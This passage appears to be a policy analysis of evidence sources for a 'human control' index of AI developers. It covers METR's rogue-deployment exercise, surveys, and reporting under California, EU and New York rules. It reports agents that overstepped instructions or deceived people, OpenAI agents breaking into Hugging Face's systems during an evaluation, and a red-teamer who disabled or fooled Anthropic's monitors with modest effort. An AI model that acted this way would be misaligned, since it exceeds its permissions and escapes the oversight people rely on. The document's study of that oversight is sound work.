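One of the ten indicators in the Institute's information-sharing domain is whether a company answered the survey. Its evidence sheet records only whether a response arrived, so Google DeepMind, which left three questions on internal deployment blank, has the same entry as OpenAI, which left none blank. The indicator therefore gives companies a reason to return the survey but no extra reason to answer every question.

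Giving companies credit for answering a questionnaire makes some sense in an index of safety practices, because openness is one of the practices the panel grades. In a human control index, it would confuse openness with control, since a company could answer every question and report that people review almost nothing. Coders should count the company's reply toward evidence coverage and base the score on what it wrote.

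The five companies that replied also have the five highest overall grades. This is probably because companies that publish a lot give the panel more to credit and also tend to answer surveys. The survey itself can hardly be the main cause, since it is one of 37 indicators. Replying also seems to have helped Z.ai little, since it got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which didn't reply. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can hardly tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

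Candid answers can also draw criticism. The Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterward. Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the question on timing blank and received no such recommendation, though their outside testers may have finished just as late. OpenAI still led the risk assessment domain, so the panel does not appear to have punished it much. But a communications department that compares the three outcomes will see no reason to answer next time.

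The Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it, so every reply counts as a claim in the sense used earlier for published documents. The Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

A coder who took every answer at face value would rank Z.ai first on the stopping part of control, which would be a strange result. On another survey question, about emergency response, Z.ai ticked every listed item, including a successful test within the past 12 months of rolling back a model, internal deployments included. If true, that is very good evidence on stopping. OpenAI ticked none of the items, but wrote that it can roll models back quickly and mentioned that it had withdrawn an overly flattering update of its GPT-4o model the year before. Anthropic supplied links to its policies.

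OpenAI's example is the only one of the three that outsiders could check, because ChatGPT users could see that the update was gone. But it concerns a public product, so it is only indirect evidence about the company's internal systems. The coder could fairly give Z.ai the higher score, with a low confidence rating, and ask Z.ai for the date of the test and a record of the result.

The Institute also picked indicators on which public evidence could distinguish the companies. On tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, it considers only public releases, because companies disclose too little about internal deployments. This is sensible for an index that compares safety practices in general, but a human control index that did the same would have to leave out most of its subject.

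### Errors between the reply and the score

Outsiders can check how the Institute handled the replies because it publishes them. The evidence sheet on internal monitoring quotes Anthropic as describing a "nuanced rigorous approach" to safeguards that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use. The sheet attributes the quotation to Anthropic's answer to the survey question on safeguards, but the published table has a blank for that answer. If the quotation is right, the number of unexplained blanks falls from eight to seven.

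Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the panel's evidence sheet lists the implementation as still in progress. The Institute also asked whether companies had released the same model version they tested, and it seems to have printed Google's answer, which is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, under OpenAI as well. According to the evidence sheet, OpenAI released the version it tested.

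These are small slips in a document of about 125 pages, and they may not have affected any grade. But the experts had both the sheets and the replies, so two of them could have read different statements about the same company. On a five-step scale, the difference between "fully implemented" and "in progress" could easily move a score by one step. An index should keep every original reply and link each score to the reply it is based on.

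### METR's confidential exercise

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This question is narrower than human control but overlaps with three parts of it: reviewing actions, stopping the AI, and learning of failures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

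1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR tested these models and some public ones. It added material from system cards and other publications, and the findings of the red-teaming exercise at Anthropic described earlier.
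3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft one week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve the report or stop it.

METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

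METR had a big advantage over the Institute's survey because it did not depend only on what companies told it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists its other evidence on what agents could do, including six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. A company that understated its model's abilities would have risked METR finding out. Access to a model helps less with claims about staff, since no test of the model can establish, for example, how many engineers read the agents' code last month.

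Confidentiality also let companies share information that none of them would have put on the Institute's form. For instance, some told METR about incidents in which agents had overstepped their instructions or deceived someone. A coder scoring the fourth part of control would want these records.

### Why the exercise yields no company scores

METR discloses how this access limited its report. A company could withdraw at any point before it had approved any non-public information for the report, and METR would not have mentioned the withdrawal. Companies could also remove or anonymize facts about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly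 relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

That last decision alone makes it impossible to score individual companies. According to METR, the companies' real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. Suppose one company deserves a 3 for its monitoring and another a 1. METR's statement would still be true if those scores were swapped, so a coder learns only that the companies should not all get the same score.

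The other limits would bias the scores upward. Suppose a company gives METR ten facts about how it reviews agents' work, five favorable and five not, and approves all the favorable ones but only two of the rest. A coder would see seven facts, five of them (about 71%) favorable, although the true share is half. Nothing in the report suggests that any company was this selective, but a reader could not tell if one had been.

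METR's statement about redactions does not fully solve this problem. METR says that, apart from the cases it marks, no company removed anything important to its conclusions, but those conclusions are about rogue deployments. Who decides what the agents work on matters a great deal for human control but might matter little for rogue deployments, so a company could have removed that information without METR marking it.

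Companies' option to leave without disclosure affects the sample in a similar way. If companies with weak monitoring were more likely to leave, those that stayed would look better than the industry as a whole. METR doesn't say whether any company left, and the terms it offered don't allow it to.

A coder can still use individual facts from the exercise when METR attaches a company's name to them. An appendix to the METR report includes information from Anthropic and the red-teaming findings. The METR researcher who played a misbehaving AI at Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But according to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming, as they would for a model that reasons in writing. It would be unfair to hold such detailed evidence against Anthropic when comparing it with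 a participant about which METR published nothing similar. Work on a single company, such as METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), doesn't have this attribution problem.

METR probably needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation, as one reader of the report commented online, since the companies took part voluntarily. With stricter terms, METR might have had two participants, or none. The terms it accepted could be seen as conceding too much, but they were better than in some earlier evaluations, where companies could review and approve what METR published. METR thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

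### A second round and embedded evaluators

METR wrote in May that it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A second round could produce company scores if METR and the companies agreed, before anyone knew the answers, on a short list of facts that METR would publish for every participant by name. If a company then refused to release one of these facts, METR would print "withheld" instead. METR could also announce the participants at the start, so that readers could see if one dropped out.

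Under this arrangement, the companies would give up some control but would not necessarily reveal any trade secrets, because METR would check the logs in private and publish only which of five answers the logs support. The private reports METR has already written for each company may contain much of the information needed to choose those answers.

Embedded evaluators could provide even better evidence. These are outsiders who work inside a company for a long time with access to its systems and staff, so they can watch how engineers review agents' work instead of asking about it. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

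A coder counts both promises as policies. They become evidence about control once a named evaluator has started work. The quality of that evidence depends on when the evaluator started, which systems the evaluator can see, and what the evaluator may publish without permission. The redactions in METR's recent study of Anthropic show how much permission to publish matters.

### The OECD's reporting framework

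A third questionnaire is part of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes developers' full answers online. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework is voluntary and started in February 2025. The questions cover seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The Institute calls the framework the first globally standardized way for developers to disclose their safety practices in comparable detail.

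Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made substantive submissions. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, nor did the three Chinese companies, which are not based in a G7 country.

| | AI Safety Index survey | METR's exercise | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Five of nine companies | Four companies | Three of the same nine |
| Confidential facts | Companies leave them out | Companies share them with METR | Whatever a company submits becomes public |
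| What readers see | The replies | A report on the industry, with the non-public facts that companies approved | The submissions |
| Check on the answers | Public scrutiny | METR's own tests, for claims about models | Public scrutiny |

In an OECD submission, a company reports on its own practices using a standard form, so a coder can find each company's account of how it manages incidents under the same heading. The Institute argues that publication puts a company's reputation at risk and lets outsiders examine what it wrote. This works for claims that outsiders can contradict, but a false claim about who reads the agents' code would come to light only if an employee noticed it and was willing to speak.

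Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in all three exercises. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI took part in none, so a human control index that relied on questionnaires would have almost no evidence on them. Its evidence on Meta would come more from METR's exercise and the Institute's survey than from the OECD.

### Writing questions that a coder can use

Some questions in the Institute's survey are good and others caused trouble, often depending on whether they concern a fact with a date. The question on the timing of outside tests is about something that happened to a particular model, and OpenAI and Meta each answered it in one word. The questions on testing and safeguards are about what a company requires, so even a full answer would give a coder only the company's policy.

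Dates also prevent misunderstandings. The Institute asked about outside tests of each company's most capable public model and gave examples including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The examples were already out of date, so the companies answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind noted this next to several of its answers. Without such notes, a coder might have recorded an answer for the wrong model and possibly the wrong year. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions because nothing had changed since the previous survey, so a reader has to find the old replies and trust that the questions were the same.

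Making a company pick from a set of fixed answers keeps it from evading the question, but this only works if each question covers a single fact. One of the Institute's options on internal testing combines situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming, AI research and hacking. A company that has strict rules for one of these and none for another cannot choose truthfully. The Institute also asked whether companies had commissioned tests from organizations with no financial or governance ties to them. Google DeepMind answered yes, then explained that it pays its testers, though the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. It would have been better to ask separately whether outsiders tested the model and whether the company paid them.

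Companies will object that closed answers are too crude. Anthropic has said that its safeguards depend on the product and the use, which is probably true, and practice surely differs between teams at every large developer. The solution is to ask about a smaller class of actions and add a space for comments, but the comments must not replace the answer. OpenAI pointed out that the Institute's form had automatically selected "Other" because the company had typed an explanation.

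The options should also include "we do not know" and "we will not say". In the Institute's survey, only the opening question on whistleblowing let a company state that it preferred not to answer. A company could leave any other question blank, which may mean that it never measured the figure, that it will not release it, or that somebody forgot to answer. With separate options, a coder can enter "unknown" in the first case and "withheld" in the second. Z.ai's legitimate blank shows that a "does not apply" option is also necessary.

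Finally, an index should ask, for each answer, for the name and position of someone who has seen the relevant records and confirms that the answer matches them. This person has a reputation to lose, and the coder knows whom to ask if something is unclear. The Institute instead sent every company a link that colleagues could share to fill in the form together, which is convenient but leaves no one person responsible.

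A question for the human control index might then look like this.

*Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, AI agents may have changed the code that your company uses to train models. What share of these changes did a person read before they took effect?*

- Less than 5%
- At least 5% but less than 50%
- At least 50% but less than 90%
- At least 90% but not all
- All
- Does not apply, because agents made no such changes
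- We do not know, because nobody at the company has measured this
- We know but will not say

*How did you establish this: a count from logs, a sample, or an estimate by staff? Who confirms the answer?*

The cut-offs are arbitrary, but they avoid vague words such as "most". A company whose staff read 51% of the changes would have to tick the third option, as would one whose staff read 80%. The follow-up on method gives the coder a basis for the confidence rating, because a count from logs is better than a guess by a manager. The "we do not know" option should be worded so that respondents can't tick it just because they haven't asked the right colleague. Otherwise, coders would enter "unknown" for figures that the company has.

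The question doesn't cover whether the person who read the change understood it. It also covers only one of the kinds of consequential action in the example indicator, so an index would need a few more questions like it, for instance on security settings. But each additional question makes companies less likely to finish the form, so ten precise questions on internal use are probably better than 35 on everything.

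The attestation could backfire, because a company's lawyers may not let an engineer sign anything, or may insist on answering "we will not say" throughout. A voluntary questionnaire can't prevent this, whereas a law can require a company to answer and penalize it for lying. Still, a signed refusal is more useful to a coder than a blank answer, because it establishes that the company has the figure, which a later whistleblower, auditor or court case may reveal.

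## What regulators can see and what they may pass on

California and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to report on risks from their models. New York will follow in January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law. But most of what developers report about internal use goes to officials who have little freedom to share it with a coder.

| Law | What the developer hands over | Who receives it, and when | What the public may see | Status in December 2026 |
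|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; every three months or on another reasonable schedule, incidents within 15 days | Safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions; a yearly anonymized report on incidents | In force; first yearly report due on 1 January 2027 |
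| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Model reports; reports of serious incidents; whatever the European Commission requests | The Commission's AI Office; model reports when a model goes on the market, incidents within two to 15 days | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, in some cases | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as in California, plus a registration | An office in the Department of Financial Services; every three months, incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

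### What California collects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office accepts these summaries and incident reports through an online portal, which is described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

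The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Catastrophic risk is a different subject from human control, so a company could conclude that its agents pose little catastrophic risk because they behave well, and never mention that nobody reads the code they write. Charnock and colleagues also note that the act doesn't specify what information about internal deployments developers should disclose, so one company could send figures on human review while another sends only general reassurance.

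These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must limit access to them to personnel with a specific need to know. Incident reports are also exempt, but the office or the state's attorney general may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, mentions this permission while discussing the quarterly summaries, but the clause lists only incident reports and reports from employees. The yearly public report covers only incidents, so the act provides no way for information from the summaries to reach the public, even as an industry total.

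These limits apply only to the office, and nothing in SB 53 stops a company from publishing its own summaries. People compiling an index should therefore ask every covered company for them and score a refusal as "withheld". Coders can be more confident in that score here than elsewhere, because a company that follows the law should have the summaries.

The rules on redaction are also useful to coders. A company may redact the documents it must publish to the extent needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. If a coder marks a passage as withheld in 2026, a court or investigator could still obtain it in 2030, and coders could then revise the 2026 score.

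SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company in the top category, that is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Companies probably fear being caught in a lie more than they fear the fine.

### Which incidents California hears about

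Incident reports would be the best evidence on the fourth part of control, learning of failures. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
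- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second category can apply to a catastrophe that damages only property, but the act requires more than $1 billion in damage. Only the last category requires no actual harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that late amendments narrowed some categories to events that result in harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. The incident caused no known deaths or injuries and no known losses above $1 billion, so it would probably have been reportable only if it met the test for deception, and lawyers could dispute at length whether it did.

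Governor Gavin Newsom seems to consider the definition too narrow. His order of 18 September asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar request, asking that the law require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. The recommendations that came out of Newsom's order appeared on 18 November and would widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout development and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency (summarised in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). They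 are not law, so coders scoring 2026 have to use the narrow definition.

The short official report form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use. Someone with access could still learn how soon the company noticed the incident. Suppose a developer reports on 10 June an incident dated 1 March. If the developer met the 15-day reporting deadline, it discovered the incident no earlier than 26 May, so the incident went unnoticed for at least 86 days. That would be strong evidence for a low score, but a coder could use it only if they knew both dates and the company's name.

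### What the European Commission can demand

In the EU, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories send the AI Office a model report that explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable and how they use the model, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of other models. An official could tell from this whether the company has AI systems checking other AI systems. The code requires signatories to publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive material. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance another way.

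Article 91 of the act also lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to demand further information.

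The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers began. A coder should not change a score because a company received a request, since a regulator may question careful companies as well as careless ones. The answers would be much more useful, but coders may never see them, because Article 78 obliges the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

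It is also unclear how far the act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper think it covers most such models. Under Article 3, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. According to Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a developer that builds its own model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper believe systems for speeding up commercial model development wouldn't qualify.

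Recital 97 contains another exemption, for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for third parties and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, which probably include the most advanced ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. On balance this supports Kwon and Casper's reading, though a company could still contest it. The dispute matters because the code requires the detailed model report only when a developer places a model on the market. If their reading fails, the AI Office will mainly receive the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, neither of which would show how staff supervise the agents from day to day.

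### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, so its summaries will probably have the same weaknesses. The act's main addition is that large developers must register with the state and renew every two years. Kwon and Casper note that California has no such register and relies on officials to work out which companies the law covers. A register would give an index an official list of developers to score, although the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The duties begin in 2027, too late to produce evidence for the 2026 scores.

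The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with Illinois's SB 315. All three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can examine the logs behind a company's summary, so audits could give coders evidence that the other two laws do not.

But an audit of whether a company follows its own framework will show only as much human control as the framework requires. If a framework requires engineers to spot-check 10% of agents' consequential changes, a company that checks exactly 10% passes the audit and still earns a 1 on the example indicator. An index would need the auditor to publish both the verdict and the percentage, or at least the category the percentage falls in.

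California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, signed in September 2026, that create a compulsory register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for verification organizations. Auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. Registration was to become compulsory in 2029, but Governor Newsom's order moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

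### How internal use escapes the rules

Two American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require a developer's framework to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper find that neither law defines "extensively", which leaves an important threshold open. One developer might consider use extensive when ten researchers have access and another when the whole company does, so their summaries could describe quite different stages of use.

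Internal models also change continuously. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, although the company considered each change too small to disclose. A yearly index can tolerate a three-month delay. The developer's control over which changes to disclose is a more serious problem, because a coder comparing two quarterly summaries could miss an unreported change and record the year as stable.

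Their broadest objection is that regulators must know something about an internal system before they can ask about it, and an internal system has no outside users whose complaints could alert them. For example, a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which companies to approach. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a system left its developer's custody.

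Scholars disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach of trusting companies to manage their risks and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in the law. The text supports Kwon and Casper on internal use. The office must review incident reports from developers, but the act doesn't require it to review the quarterly summaries or entitle it to the data behind them. The attorney general could sue over a false summary, but would first need a reason to suspect that it was false. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Newsom's September order asked for proposals to have an independent organization verify the risk assessments that companies file, which suggests that he also sees a gap.

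For now, a coder who somehow obtained a quarterly summary should treat it as a claim by the company. It carries a little more weight than a blog post because the company sent it to a public authority.

### A proposed standard for the reports

Regulators could pass on more useful evidence if developers gave them more. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single report designed to satisfy California, New York and the EU code. A developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The safety case would address the threat of a model misbehaving on its own initiative and the threat of an employee or contractor misusing or stealing one. For each threat, the developer would discuss means, motive and opportunity.

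Three questions determine when a report is due.

1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than any model the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a way that makes bad behavior harder to rule out. If the answer is no, this standard requires nothing further.
2. Has anything undermined the last safety case, such as a jump in capability or a serious unforeseen incident? If so, the company updates the case within 14 days.
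3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? Then the company sends a quarterly report, which may largely repeat the previous one.

The evidence on opportunity comes closest to what coders need. Developers would report how much AI-written code they merge into production systems without human review, which bears directly on the example indicator. They would describe models' role in approving training runs, allocating computing power and deciding on releases, which would help coders score the setting of goals. They would also report whether models can raise their own level of access and what fraction of known bad behaviors the monitors catch. The list doesn't include a test of shutting a system down, so coders would still lack the best evidence on stopping.

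Delaney and colleagues would let developers leave items out only if they explained why the evidence was uninformative in their case. They want the explanation because a regulator otherwise can't tell an intentional omission from a gap in the assessment. Coders have the same difficulty with every document a company publishes, and an explanation would often let them choose between "withheld", "unknown" and "does not apply".

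Still, a safety case can be good even when humans have very little control over the model. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important in the long run, because highly capable models that a company uses widely may have both the means and the opportunity to cause harm. A developer might show convincingly that its model has no inclination to misbehave, and use that to justify letting it work almost unsupervised. The regulator could reasonably accept that argument, but the coder would still have to give the developer a low score for human control.

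The proposal has no legal force, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no minimum standard for how a company manages these risks. A regulator could still recommend the proposal as a template. If developers used it, officials would hold figures relevant to human control, and an index would need a way to obtain them.

### Publishing totals only

Regulators find aggregate data easiest to publish, and SB 53 already requires a report of this kind. Each year, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports.

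NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. The system publishes more than totals, but the published accounts still can't support scores. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and in return the FAA offers limited protection from penalties for unintentional violations. NASA's analysts can contact the sender with questions, then remove the names of people and companies before publishing the account in a searchable database.

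These accounts are very good at showing how things go wrong, but they can't show how often, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of events people report. If the database holds 50 accounts of an error one year and 100 the next, pilots may have made the error twice as often, or they may have become more willing to admit it. Readers also can't use the accounts to compare airlines, because NASA removes the airline's name.

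California's report has an advantage over NASA's database because the law requires developers to report, but it has the same weakness for scoring individual companies. If the office announces six incidents across five covered developers, any one developer may have had none or all six. The office could say more about how each incident happened, but with so few companies, readers might then guess which one was involved.

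A total of zero is the exception, because it would show for each developer that the office had reviewed no incidents from it. But zero is quite likely when the threshold for reporting is so high that an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not meet it, so it would be a mistake to raise any developer's score because of it.

Outsiders could hardly check such a total, although the legislature could ask the office how it calculated the figure. A developer might also lawfully drop out of the count in future, because SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even one that does not require reports to California. Aggregates therefore belong in the text that accompanies a human control index's scores.

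### Letting coders read the records

At the other extreme, a regulator could clear some coders to read the confidential files and score each developer on every indicator for which the files contain evidence. This arrangement makes the most use of expert judgment, since the coders could weigh contradictory documents or notice an evasive answer.

At present, coders would often find less in regulators' files than they hoped. A coder with full access to California's quarterly summaries would know what each company told the state about catastrophic risk, but might not learn how many of the AI agents' actions anyone reviewed. Files from an EU evaluation would be more useful, since the Commission can obtain documents and test the model.

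Access would also require changes to the law or a generous reading of it. SB 53 restricts the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know, and an academic who fills in an index is unlikely to qualify. In the EU, the Commission could appoint one of the index's coders as an expert, but confidentiality rules would bind that person, who could not simply reuse the evidence for the index.

Only other people with the same clearance could check the result. If two coders gave a developer a 1 after reading its file, they could publish the number but not their reasons, and the developer could complain that it had no way to answer them. It would help to clear at least three coders and publish how far they agreed, because readers could then see whether the score depended on one person's opinion. The regulator would also have to let coders publish scores without its approval. Otherwise it could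 protect itself by blocking a low score for a company it was supposed to supervise.

### Letting the regulator answer fixed questions

A less intrusive option would be for coders to send the regulator a few multiple-choice questions, which officials would answer after examining the files. An official might report that people at a named developer read at least 50% but less than 90% of agents' changes to training code before the changes took effect. Coders could then score that developer without seeing its logs.

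The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, publishes conclusions in a similar way. Its yearly Safeguards Statement groups countries by how much the agency can conclude about them:

- Some countries have accepted both comprehensive safeguards and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. If the agency completes its evaluation and finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it concludes that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.
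- If a country has comprehensive safeguards but no protocol, or the wider evaluation is unfinished, the conclusion covers only the material that the country declared.
- If a country has no required safeguards agreement in force, the agency draws no conclusion.

The statement does not include the inspection files, but it identifies the countries in each group, so readers learn what the agency concluded and how much it could check. An index should show both as well. For each answer, a regulator could say whether officials examined the company's records, relied on the company's own statement, or had too little evidence to answer. Coders could then give a high confidence rating in the first case and a low one in the second, and leave the item missing in the third.

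The comparison makes today's AI regulators look better informed than they are. The IAEA has its own inspectors, cameras, seals and samples, whereas California's office has only a summary written by the developer, so it could honestly give only the weaker kind of answer. The Commission could give the stronger kind if it used its powers of evaluation. But Article 91 requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, so the Commission could demand a figure only if it needed it for its own supervision, not merely to supply an index.

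The law would also have to allow officials to publish the answers. SB 53 has no clause letting the office publish conclusions drawn from the summaries. California's legislature could add one if it revises the reporting rules in response to the November recommendations. Developers may object that even a category is confidential. That objection would be weaker if the regulator asked every company the same questions and published all the answers on the same day.

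Outsiders would still have to trust the officials who read the files. Governments on the IAEA's board can question the agency and compare its conclusions with their own intelligence, but an index has no comparable audience. A second team, perhaps from an independent verification organization, could answer a random sample of the questions from the same files without seeing the first team's answers. If the two teams agreed on 18 of 20 answers, coders could rely on the rest with some confidence, but if they agreed on only 11, the questions would need rewriting before anyone used them to score a company.

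## Whistleblowers, leaks and investigative reporting

Employees already know much of what a regulator would have to look up in company files. An engineer who approves AI agents' changes knows whether anyone reads them, and can tell an official, a journalist or the public. But the coders who assign scores can't count on having such evidence when they need it, and it comes from people who may have their own reasons for speaking.

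### What insiders know

Insiders are the best source on whether staff follow a company's published rules. In July 2024, for example, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests of the GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. Its unnamed sources said the company had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though an employee involved in the tests conceded that the team had squeezed them into a single week. An accurate safety framework and system card could still leave this out.

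Insiders can also explain records that would otherwise mislead. A log may show that an engineer approved 300 changes in one day, and a colleague can add that the engineer opened almost none of them.

Insiders usually can't supply an overview. Suppose an engineer reports that 12 consequential changes by AI agents took effect in March without anyone reading them. If agents made 15 such changes across the company that month, people reviewed at most a fifth of them. The 12 would barely affect the proportion reviewed if agents made 30,000. The engineer may know the total for one team, but probably not for the company.

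The report would still be useful because twelve verified cases rule out a 4 on the example indicator. To choose among the four lower scores, the coder would also need to know which team the engineer worked in, how many changes that team's agents made, and whether other teams worked the same way.

Some insiders warn about AI in general without describing how their company works. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, partly because, he said, those who build AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over. His warning may be important, but it doesn't answer any question in a human control index. Second-hand references to whistleblowers don't help either. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation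 (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to regulate AI but didn't describe any of them, so a coder would have to find the original accounts.

### The channels and whom they protect

Before 2024, former OpenAI employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to Vox, which broke the story, the agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. A coder in 2023 could therefore have taken former employees' silence as a good sign, without knowing that they had signed anything.

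In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53 closed part of this gap in January 2026. Developers may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence one, for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

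The act also requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework that engineers will review agents' changes and they don't, an employee who reports this is reporting a violation. Coders need this kind of evidence most. But the act's protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. California's general whistleblower law may protect the others if they report a suspected violation to the government.

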